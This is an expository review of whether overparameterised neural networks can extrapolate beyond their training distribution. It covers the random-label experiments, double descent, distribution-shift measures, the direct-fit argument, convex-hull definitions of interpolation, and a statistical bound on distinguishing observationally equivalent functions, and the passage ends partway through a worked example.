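# Extrapolation beyond the training distribution in overparameterised neural networks, and what it implies about what they learn

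## Background: training, exact fitting and the kinds of distribution shift

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the function gives roughly the right output on a collection of examples. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region, combinations or lengths that those examples cover, such as adding two twenty-digit numbers after training only on five-digit ones. People have long complained that networks extrapolate badly. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) traced the odd behaviour of a diagnosis network to a task that required extrapolation as well as interpolation. They blamed the poor match between task and technique rather than the network itself.

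### Training and overparameterisation

Take *n* training examples, each a pair of an input *x* (say, the pixel values of a photograph) and a label *y* (what the photograph shows). For any setting of the weights the network turns *x* into an output *h(x)*, and a loss function ℓ measures how far *h(x)* lies from *y*, for instance as the square of the difference. Training lowers the average loss over the examples,

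$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i),$$

and nearly always does so by gradient descent. The computer starts from random weights, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the average, moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice it estimates the direction from a few examples at a time, a variant known as stochastic gradient descent.

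Networks are trained to a low average loss on the examples so that they will do well on new inputs. To prove anything about performance on those inputs, theorists have to assume something about where they come from. The usual assumption, stated in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), is that the training examples and the new ones come from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution.

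A network is overparameterised if it has enough adjustable weights to fit every training example exactly, usually in many different ways. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, *h(xᵢ) = yᵢ*, so *n* examples give *n* equations in *W* unknowns, where *W* is the number of weights. The blog post *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* considers small changes to the weights, starting from one exact fit, that leave all *n* outputs the same. These changes must satisfy *n* linear conditions, which leaves at least *W* − *n* independent directions. The exact fits form a surface in the space of weights, and training ends somewhere on it.

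Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can exactly fit any outputs on *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights, a small network by the standards of 2016. The count is only a rough guide to practice, since a network with billions of weights may still not fit its data exactly if the dataset is even larger, as may happen with language models.

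### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Their experiment showed that it can. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained four standard networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks with the same settings on a copy of the data in which every training label was replaced with a random one. The results below come from runs without regularisers, which are methods of discouraging memorisation, such as a penalty on large weights. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

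| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

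Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks that fitted random labels had learned nothing useful for classifying new images. They could not have, because the labels were unrelated to the images. The ease of the fitting surprised people, as random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share corrupted, because the networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorised the rest.

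An exact fit alone is therefore not evidence for or against a network having learned a general pattern. Regularisers do not account for good test accuracy either, since adding random cropping and a weight penalty raised the Inception network's accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The older theory of learning offered guarantees for learners that choose from a restricted set of functions, which excludes networks that can fit random labels. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the theory leaves the success on true labels unexplained but is not wrong, since the absence of a guarantee is not a prediction of failure. Most attempts at an explanation appeal to inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well.

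All of this concerns new images from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the assumption that old and new data share a single distribution as a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, and add that it is not at issue in this puzzle. Extrapolation does put it at issue, because the new data come from a different distribution.

### Double descent

Statisticians had long taught that exact fitting is dangerous. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new data first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues measured what happens as flexibility increases further. In one experiment, they trained a simple kind of two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and varied the number of adjustable coefficients. Test error fell, then climbed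 to a peak at 10,000 coefficients, where the model could only just fit every example and had no predictive value, and then fell again to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Their explanation is that a model with barely enough coefficients must take an irregular shape to fit every point, while a much larger one has many possible exact fits, and a training procedure that favours small coefficients selects a smoother one. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), double descent was on record about three decades before and also occurs in linear models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices, such as stopping early, remove the peak.

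### Two meanings of "interpolation"

Belkin and colleagues say that a network interpolates when it reaches zero training error. Others, such as Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, use the word for prediction on new inputs that lie among the training data, whether inside their convex hull or just close to some of them. From here on, "exact fit" means zero or near-zero error on the training examples, and "interpolation" means prediction for inputs that lie among them, though each author has to specify what "among" means.

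Knowing that a method fits its examples exactly is very little help in predicting its output beyond them. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, describes a method that predicts by averaging the labels of the nearest examples, with weights that grow without limit as the input approaches an example, so that the curve passes through every data point. Given fifty noisy points scattered around the line *y* = *x* between 0 and 1, the curve stays close to the line, apart from a spike at each point, and goes flat beyond the last point. Mitra takes the flat stretch as typical and argues that learners that fit exactly will not in general extrapolate without prior knowledge about the function outside the data. But the curve goes flat here because the method averages labels, and an average can never exceed the largest label. A polynomial through the same fifty points also fits them exactly, but it heads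 rapidly towards infinity outside the interval. Ordinary straight-line regression misses nearly every point but continues the slope correctly.

### Four ways to leave the training distribution

An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. That covers at least four different situations:

- The input lies outside the numerical range of the examples: a network that has seen temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees gets a reading of 45.
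- The input combines familiar parts in a new way: the training images show red squares, red hearts and blue squares, and the new image shows a blue heart.
- The input is longer than any example: a network trained on five-digit sums gets a twenty-digit one.
- A cue no longer goes with the same label: most low digits in training are red and most high digits green, and in the test the colours are the other way round.

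Inputs with new ranges, new combinations or greater lengths fall outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that distribution can produce. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) defines extrapolation in terms of this support. When a cue changes, the inputs can stay within the support. For example, if a few low digits in the training set were green, green 3s are within the support and only their frequency has changed.

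Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this contrast into a measurement. Let *z* stand for features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit, with density *p* in training and *q* in testing. Diversity shift adds up the probability of features that occur on one side only. Correlation shift looks at features that occur on both sides and asks how much their relation to the label differs:

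$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

where *S* contains the features that one of the two distributions never produces and *T* the features that both produce. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. On Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits built for this purpose, reversing the link between colour and label gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of 0.00. Leaving the link alone and turning the test digits blue gave 0.00 and 0.93.

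These formulas do not cover everything on the list. Ye and colleagues assume that the features that determine the label occur in both training and testing, under the same rule. A twenty-digit sum breaks that assumption, because the digits that determine the answer are themselves the new part. The four situations also overlap. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which the training images show only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test images mix shapes and colours freely. A blue square is then both a new combination and a case in which colour no longer predicts shape. Something similar happens with sequences of operations. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the shift is in how often each operation occupies each position or follows each other operation, and a network that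 has learned to associate an operation with a position fails when that association breaks.

Results on one kind of shift may not hold for another. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with fifteen methods designed for out-of-distribution performance, on four image collections in which diversity shift dominates and three in which correlation shift does. No method beat ordinary training consistently on both groups. Three methods beat ordinary training under diversity shift but did worse than it under correlation shift, and two did the reverse. Most of the gaps were small, often under one percentage point, so the rankings are less reliable than the general pattern. Several gaps were large, and the largest were on Colored MNIST, where ordinary training scored 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. Three of the methods scored above 50% there, and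 the best of them, invariant risk minimisation, reached 60.2%. On photographs of faces, the same method did slightly worse than ordinary training (85.4% against 87.2%). These were all image tasks, so they give no direct evidence about longer inputs or larger numbers.

### What a held-out test set measures

The standard check on a trained network is to set some examples aside at random before training and count its mistakes on them afterwards. This is in-distribution testing. It separates the two outcomes in the random-label experiment very well, but it measures none of the four shifts, because the held-out examples share the range, the combinations, the lengths and the correlations of the training examples. (A rare combination may by chance turn up only in the held-out part, but it then counts for as little in the score as it does in the data.)

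Held-out error estimates the average error over the training distribution, so it does not measure error on inputs that distribution never produces. Two networks could agree on every five-digit sum, and so get identical scores, but disagree on every twenty-digit sum. Held-out error also misses failures caused by a cue whose relation to the label later changes. If colour matches the label in 90% of images, including the held-out ones, a network that uses only colour scores 90%. The same network scores 10% if the colours are reversed so that they match in only 10% of images. Collecting data from several places helps only if the cue's strength varies between them; otherwise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, nothing in the data shows that the cue is unstable. Ye and colleagues chose their training settings for Colored MNIST using data from the test environment, reasoning that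 very high accuracy in the training environments often goes with low accuracy in new ones.

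## The argument that networks interpolate and therefore cannot extrapolate

Held-out scores do not show how a network behaves outside its training distribution, so people who think that networks cannot extrapolate usually argue from how networks learn. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) give a detailed version of this argument from neuroscience in *Direct-fit to nature*, where they ask how brains learn to recognise faces and use language. They treat brains and artificial networks as systems that both learn by adjusting an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of examples. They call this direct fit, meaning regularised exact fitting to dense data without modelling the process that produced the data. They compare it to natural selection, which adapts organisms to their surroundings without any model of those surroundings.

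### The direct-fit argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An overparameterised network fits its examples by local computation. It places a new input among similar past inputs and gives an output close to theirs, much as a nearest-neighbour or averaging method does.
2. Local computation supplies no rule for inputs outside the region that the examples cover.
3. The network therefore predicts well inside that region, which Hasson and colleagues call the interpolation zone, and fails outside it.
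4. If someone finds a rule inside the network, that rule is a property of the training data, and the network does not use it to extrapolate.

The comparison throughout is between direct-fit models and an "ideal-fit" model. If some data come from a parabola plus noise, the ideal-fit model is the parabola itself, *y* = θ₀ + θ₁*x* + θ₂*x*². Anyone who estimates the three coefficients well can predict *y* far beyond the data, provided the parabola continues there. A flexible model with no regularisation passes through every point and swings wildly in between. A direct-fit model also has many more weights than the parabola has coefficients, but regularisation keeps it smooth between the points. It can predict as well as the parabola inside the interpolation zone, and the difference in their predictions appears only outside it.

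The claim about rules goes further than the rest. Hasson and colleagues accept that people often find familiar variables inside trained networks, but they think the variables are there because the experimenter built the training data around them. They make the same complaint about neuroscience, where an experimenter who varies one feature of an image and holds everything else constant will tend to find brain activity that follows that feature. But everything a network learns comes from its data, its design or its training procedure, and a rule that came from the data could still produce the outputs. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the internal variable and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

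People still make the argument in similar terms. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) concludes that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data", and draws this from the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region *K*, and any ε > 0, the theorem guarantees that some network *g* satisfies

$$\sup_{x\in K}|f(x)-g(x)|<\varepsilon .$$

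The theorem places no condition on *g* outside *K*, but *g* may still be accurate there. Polynomials satisfy a theorem of the same form, and a polynomial fitted to points on a parabola may continue the parabola correctly beyond them.

### The sine, LSTM and random-walk demonstrations

To illustrate their argument, Hasson and colleagues trained a network to predict *y* from *x* on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, all with *x* between −5 and 5. The network had one input, three hidden layers of 300 units each and one output, which makes 300 + 300² + 300² + 300 = 180,600 weights, or about eighteen for every training point. They then tested it on 10,000 new points with *x* between −15 and 15. The predictions lay on the sine wave inside the training range but were poor outside it. The ideal-fit model, a sine function with one adjustable number, would have been right across the whole range.

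They repeated the test with time in place of space, using a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one value at a time and carries information forward. The training waves had frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. The network received 100 successive values of a wave and had to predict the next 100. It continued the waves correctly at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

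In their last demonstration, Hasson and colleagues used a function that still followed a sine wave between −5 and 5 but a random walk outside that range, so no simple formula described the whole curve. They retrained the first network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points from the same range. The sine formula would have failed over most of it. They think the real world is more like this curve than like a pure sine wave. If so, a model that can fit whatever data it is given will do better than a simple rule that holds only in part of the world.

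### What one toy function can establish

The sine experiment shows that a network can fit a pattern closely and still fail to continue it. But the evidence for the wider claim, that networks "lack the ability to extrapolate", is thin. It consists of failures by two networks on one family of curves, with one training run described for each network. Extrapolation might succeed with a different network or a different curve.

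These failures also don't show that fitting by gradient descent is to blame. Gradient descent could fit the one-number sine model to the same 10,000 points, and if it found the right frequency, the model would extrapolate. The relevant difference between that model and the network is the set of functions each can represent. Hasson and colleagues grant that a different architecture can improve the prediction of a sine wave at a particular frequency. They respond with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which a method that does better on one problem must do worse on another. But this limit isn't specific to neural networks. It also applies to ideal-fit models, since the sine formula is useless for a parabola.

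The random-walk demonstration also makes the network's failure on the sine wave harder to interpret. Both curves follow a sine wave between −5 and 5, but beyond that one continues as a sine wave and the other becomes a random walk. No learner that saw only the points in that range could be right about both, and the formal version of this point applies far beyond sine waves. On the pure sine wave, the network failed to make the guess that the experimenters knew to be correct. So the demonstration gives a reason to ask which guesses networks tend to make, but it does not show that they make none, or that their guesses are always bad.

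One-dimensional examples may also mislead about harder problems. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for some classes of function, and finds that how much it slows convergence depends on the dimension. In one dimension, the error inside the training region can shrink exponentially fast, while the error of stable extrapolation shrinks much more slowly, at an algebraic rate (a power law). In infinitely many dimensions, both errors shrink algebraically, though the rate for extrapolation may be lower. For these functions, one-dimensional examples therefore exaggerate the difference between convergence inside and outside the training region.

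### Five conditions and the case for dense sampling

Hasson and colleagues do not think that the inability to extrapolate matters much in practice. They give five conditions under which an overparameterised model will generalise:

- The world has structure, so that similar inputs tend to need similar outputs.
- The examples sample that world densely and widely.
- The model has a high-dimensional internal space in which to encode the inputs.
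- Training uses the right objective, one that rewards distinctions that matter for the task.
- Regularisation during training prevents wild behaviour between the examples.

Hasson and colleagues illustrate the need for structure with the random-label experiment. Because only the labels differed between the two runs, they infer that the explanation for good generalisation lies in the world and not in the model. But the model matters too, since a lookup table can also fit the true labels exactly and cannot classify a new image at all. The experiment fits their condition about regularisation less easily, since the Inception network generalised well from true labels without any explicit regulariser. If regularisation is necessary, the term must include the inductive bias of the architecture and gradient descent.

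A flexible model needs the right objective because it could learn so many distinctions. There are 2^10,000 ways to divide 10,000 photographs of faces into two groups, and few are useful. A network could learn to sort faces by eyelash length as readily as by identity.

The argument depends mainly on dense sampling. If the training examples cover nearly everything a system will meet, nearly every new input falls in the interpolation zone, and the system rarely needs to extrapolate. The main illustration is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million weights. It turns an image of 220 by 220 pixels in three colours (145,200 numbers) into 128 numbers. Training moves images of the same person close together in this 128-dimensional space and images of different people apart. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, FaceNet could recognise people not in the training set,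 with 95% to 99% accuracy on common benchmarks. Hasson and colleagues expect the same network to do poorly on East Asian faces if it trains only on Western ones, and on profiles if it trains only on frontal views.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) attributes the successes of machine learning in speech and vision to collecting enough data to turn the problem into interpolation. It adds that this is hard to do for many problems in science and engineering, because the data are limited. Some problems can't be turned into interpolation with any amount of data. For example, any finite set of training sums leaves out longer ones, because there is no largest whole number.

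Even for faces, no training set could fill the space of possible images. Sampling just ten values in each of *d* dimensions takes 10^*d* points, which is ten billion for *d* = 10, and an image here has 145,200 dimensions. As Hasson and colleagues say themselves, the examples can be "dense" only if faces occupy a small and orderly part of that space, where a few factors such as viewpoint, lighting and bone structure account for most of the variation. Such a region is usually called a manifold, a lower-dimensional and possibly curved surface inside a larger space, like the two-dimensional surface of the Earth in three dimensions. But a network that can place a new face correctly among the others has learned something about how faces vary, which makes it harder to maintain that the network is "effectively agnostic" about the structure of the world.

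Hasson and colleagues' own account of human thought limits the argument further. They accept that people extrapolate, for instance by discovering laws of nature, and attribute this to "System 2", or slow, deliberate thinking. They insist that System 2 can arise only from the same direct-fit connections that support fast, automatic perception. They leave open how it does so, and note that by 2020 artificial networks had begun to do things that people once thought required System 2, such as calculus. If Hasson and colleagues are right about the brain, at least one network that learns by direct fit can extrapolate.

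### The convex-hull objection

On a line, everyone agrees about which points lie between the examples. With images or text it is less clear, and one common definition uses the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points *x*₁, …, *x*_N is the set of all their weighted averages,

$$\mathrm{Hull}(X)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i=1\Big\}.$$

The convex hull of a set of points on a line is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction inside the hull of the training examples and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They mention an older usage, from Kolmogorov and Wiener in the 1940s, in which extrapolation meant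 predicting the future of a process from its past. In that sense, the LSTM extrapolated successfully whenever it continued a wave of 3 cycles per second.

Their objection is that, in high dimensions, almost no new input falls inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had made the same point a year earlier: with data of high intrinsic dimension, even ordinary generalisation to new examples from the same distribution requires extrapolation, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary. Balestriero and colleagues support it with a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). Suppose that *N* training points and one new point all come from the uniform distribution on a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull goes to zero if

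$$N<\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For *d* = 100, the right-hand side is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³. The largest image dataset in the experiments had a million training images, each with 150,528 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues also state the converse, that the probability goes to one when *N* is above this threshold. For a single new point, the threshold is far too low. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the new point lies at distance *r* from the centre. A flat cut through the point, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices a cap off the ball. If no training point lies in the cap, the whole hull is on the other side of the cut and the new point is outside it. The cap fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − *r*²), so it contains at most a fraction (1 − *r*²)^(*d*/2) of the volume. In 100 dimensions, half of all points lie more than 0.993 from the centre, and for these the fraction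 is less than 10⁻⁹³. With 10¹³ training points, the chance that even one lands in the cap is below 10⁻⁸⁰. So 10¹³ is a minimum, and it would take far more points to put a typical new point inside the hull, which strengthens their case.

Low-dimensional intuition is a poor guide to how often random points lie outside one another's convex hulls in high dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite an exact formula for points in a parallelogram, which implies that the chance of every one of ten random points in a square lying outside the convex hull of the other nine is about 1 in 5,600. In a ball of very high dimension, this happens almost every time, even with somewhat more points than dimensions.

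Balestriero and colleagues show that new points can fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The number of examples needed to enclose new points depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, because a hull does not follow the manifold's curvature. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but each point on it lies outside the hull of any other points on the circle. In their simulations, when data came from a one-dimensional curve, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. When data came from a flat four-dimensional space, the number did not grow as they placed that space inside a larger one.

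Another answer is that interpolation happens in the features a network computes rather than in the pixels. Researchers tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network describes each image with 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For comparison, they did the same with 512 random weighted sums of the pixels.

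| Images | Features | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random sums of pixels | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random sums of pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random sums of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

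With a million ImageNet training images, 90% of test images were inside the hull at 10 dimensions, 26% at 20 and 1% at 30, and the full description has 512 dimensions. The formula 2^(*d*/2)/*d* gives only about 1,100 points for *d* = 30, so again it is not a useful estimate of how many examples are enough. Training did not reliably help. At 20 and 30 dimensions, the random sums of pixels kept more CIFAR and ImageNet test images inside the hull than the trained features did. The trained features did better for MNIST, though the results varied widely between selections.

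Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models people use are already extrapolating, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model will perform. The second conclusion is sound, because a property shared by nearly all test images, including those that networks classify correctly, cannot explain why networks fail on some inputs. But the result gives no evidence that networks can handle a sine wave at *x* = 15 or sums with more digits than any in training, because all the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

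### Replies to the objection

Bonnasse-Gahot replied that the hull has to be drawn in the right space. In his example, two neurons respond most strongly at different positions along a line, and the test positions all lie between two training positions on that line. In a plot of one neuron's activity against the other's, the test positions trace a curve that bends away from the straight segment between the two training points, so none of them lies in the hull.

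He then looked for the equivalent of the line in real networks. He trained small networks with a last hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each one he trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 activities to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructs them. He fed the reconstructions back into the original network and measured its accuracy. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In these small spaces nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

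The hull result is less surprising than it looks, because with tens of thousands of training points in four dimensions, the hull of almost any cloud will contain most new points from the same source. The more important finding is that four numbers are enough for the classification. The choice of autoencoder also matters, because it can bend the space and so change which points fall inside the hull. For example, no point on a semicircular arc lies in the convex hull of other points on the arc, but if the arc is straightened into a line, any point between two others lies in their hull.

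Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that a test image's distance from its nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify it correctly. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. In both, images close to a training image tended to be classified correctly and distant ones tended to be misclassified. Once he took distance into account, being inside the hull added little, and not consistently across networks and datasets. A simple network on CIFAR-10 departed from this pattern on some measures of distance, but it was also a poor classifier.

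Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, agree with Balestriero and colleagues. They report that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images, both in pixels and in the 64 features of a trained network's last hidden layer. They dismiss as imaginary any feature space where the test images fall inside the hull, because they see no evidence for one. Bonnasse-Gahot's bottlenecks, from a year later, are a candidate for such a space. The two findings are compatible because Yousefzadeh and Mollick's concerns the features as the network computes them, while Bonnasse-Gahot's concerns a curved surface of four to eight dimensions within such features.

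They also measured how far the test images lie outside the hull. In pixel space, the distance ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaged 10%. When they replaced each test image with the closest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. They infer that the part of an image outside the hull carries information the network needs. This is probably right, but the projected images are blurred and ambiguous, and they say a person could hardly classify them either. The drop shows that the projection destroys useful detail, not that the hull is a meaningful boundary for the network.

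For comparison, Yousefzadeh and Mollick also examined a credit-risk dataset from the company FICO. There, 46% of test cases fell inside the hull, and the rest were outside by an average of only 1.5% of its diameter. A simple model achieved the best accuracy. They suggest that deep networks have an advantage on tasks that require more extrapolation. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on two datasets that differ in many other ways.

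Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, goes on to argue that spare weights are necessary for extrapolating well. Hasson and colleagues expect a model with far more weights than a simple rule would need to have no rule outside its data, whereas Yousefzadeh sees the spare weights as a way to control the model's behaviour there. A classifier divides the space of inputs with decision boundaries, which extend beyond the hull of the training examples. If a model has only just enough weights to separate the examples, its boundaries inside the hull determine its boundaries outside. With more weights, one can change the boundaries outside the hull while leaving those inside almost unchanged.

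Polynomials in one variable show how this works. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1, and the model is the straight line *y* = *x*. Any other straight line that stays within 0.001 of it on that interval can differ from it by at most 0.003 at *x* = 3. If ninth-degree polynomials are allowed, the curve *y* = *x* + 0.001*x*⁹ also stays within 0.001 of the line on the interval, but at *x* = 3 it is higher by 0.001 × 19,683, or nearly 20. There are infinitely many such curves, some above the line at *x* = 3 and some below, and they all fit the data almost equally well. Yousefzadeh therefore says that spare weights are not sufficient for good extrapolation, and that the training procedure has to select a good extension. His lemmas, in a short paper he labels work in progress, are about polynomials, so he can apply them to neural networks only by analogy. Spare weights are also necessary only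 where the simplest boundary extends wrongly. If the true relation is the straight line, the model with fewer coefficients already extrapolates correctly.

### Whether the argument needs the convex hull

The argument of Hasson and colleagues does not depend on the hull. In their sine experiment the interpolation zone is an interval, where their definition coincides with the hull definition, but for faces they describe the zone by the density and diversity of the training examples. Face recognition is their main example of interpolation, yet under the hull definition it would probably count as extrapolation. If FaceNet's 128-dimensional descriptions were spread evenly through a ball, the theorem would require at least 2⁶⁴/128, or about 10¹⁷, training images to put new faces inside the hull, and the network had 2 × 10⁸.

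The argument needs a notion of nearness, and more recent work tends to use one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough, and treats points far from the data as extrapolation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) rejects the convex hull as a practical test for out-of-distribution inputs, because in high dimensions it would flag most points. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions lie outside the hull but close to the manifold on which the data lie. He also thinks networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold. This restores the original claim in a better form, though he does not prove it.

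Nearness depends on how the inputs are represented. Freeborn describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a network to copy its input, *f*(*x*) = *x*, using only even numbers. It succeeded on new even numbers and failed on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this looks like a failure to interpolate. But if the network receives the numbers in binary, every training example ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1, so the odd numbers lie outside the hull of the training examples. Most networks also compute their own representations, and training can bring together two inputs whose pixels have little in common. If nearness is measured in those representations, a network could succeed only near its training examples and still have learned quite general features. If the interpolation zone is instead defined as wherever the network succeeds, the claim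 that networks succeed only within it is true by definition. Bonnasse-Gahot avoids this by measuring distance separately from accuracy, but his measurements cover only small image classifiers and test images from the same source as the training images.

The remaining premise is that networks fit by local computation. Hasson and colleagues illustrate this by comparison with nearest neighbours and averaging, but do not prove it. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, *z*). As Freeborn explains, such a network divides its input space into regions and applies a separate linear formula, *A*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ, in each region *k*. This structure seems to support the premise, but the formulas all come from the same weights, so an adjustment that improves the fit in one region can change the output in many others, including regions that contain no examples. In a nearest-neighbour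 method, by contrast, a new example affects only the predictions around it.

A very simple network shows that exact fitting with spare weights does not by itself rule out extrapolation. Let the network have one input, 100 hidden units that simply pass on a multiple of it, and one output that adds up multiples of theirs. It computes

$$h(x)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{100}a_i b_i\Big)x$$

and has 200 weights. Train it on two examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every setting of the weights for which the sum equals 1 fits both exactly, and there are infinitely many such settings, but all of them compute *h*(*x*) = *x*, which is correct for the rule "copy the input" at any distance from the data. This network can represent only straight lines through the origin, so it is no substitute for a practical one, and it would fail on a sine wave even inside the training range. But it has more weights than examples and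 fits the examples exactly in many ways, as the direct-fit argument supposes, and it still extrapolates. Whether a more flexible network does so depends on which of its many exact fits training selects.

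## Why training data do not settle what happens outside their range

The training examples may not identify which exact fit will extrapolate correctly. Hasson and colleagues' sine wave and random walk, for example, coincide between −5 and 5 but differ outside that range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well any method could tell such functions apart.

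### Observational equivalence

Let *W* be a window, meaning the range of inputs from which the training examples come, such as all *x* between −π and π. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be two functions, either of which might have produced the labels. Aguilar and colleagues call them observationally equivalent on the window, to within ε, if

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[(P_1(x)-P_2(x))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\le\varepsilon .$$

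The left-hand side is the root-mean-square difference between the two functions over the training distribution. The definition places no limit on how much they differ outside *W*.

Now take *n* examples whose labels are the true function's values plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at these examples and names *P*₁ or *P*₂ as the source. Proposition 1 holds for every such test:

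$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr\big[\text{the test names }P_k\text{ when }P_k\text{ is true}\big]\le\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*u*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *u*. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, a bound near 0.5 means that no test can be much better than a coin toss in the worse of the two cases. Choosing the model with the lowest training loss counts as a test, and so does choosing by held-out error or by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn.

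We can derive the bound by fixing the *n* inputs and treating the *n* labels as a single point in *n*-dimensional space. Noise scatters this point around a centre given by the values of whichever of *P*₁ and *P*₂ is true. The best test picks the nearer of the two possible centres. It fails when noise moves the point more than halfway towards the other centre, so if the centres are a distance *S* apart, it is right with probability Φ(*S*/2σ). *S*² is the sum of *n* squared differences and averages at most *n*ε². Since Φ(*S*/2σ) is a concave function of *S*², averaging over the choice of inputs gives the bound.

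For example, with *n* = 400, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the bound is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{20\times0.01}{0.4}\right)=\Phi(0.5)\approx0.69 .$$

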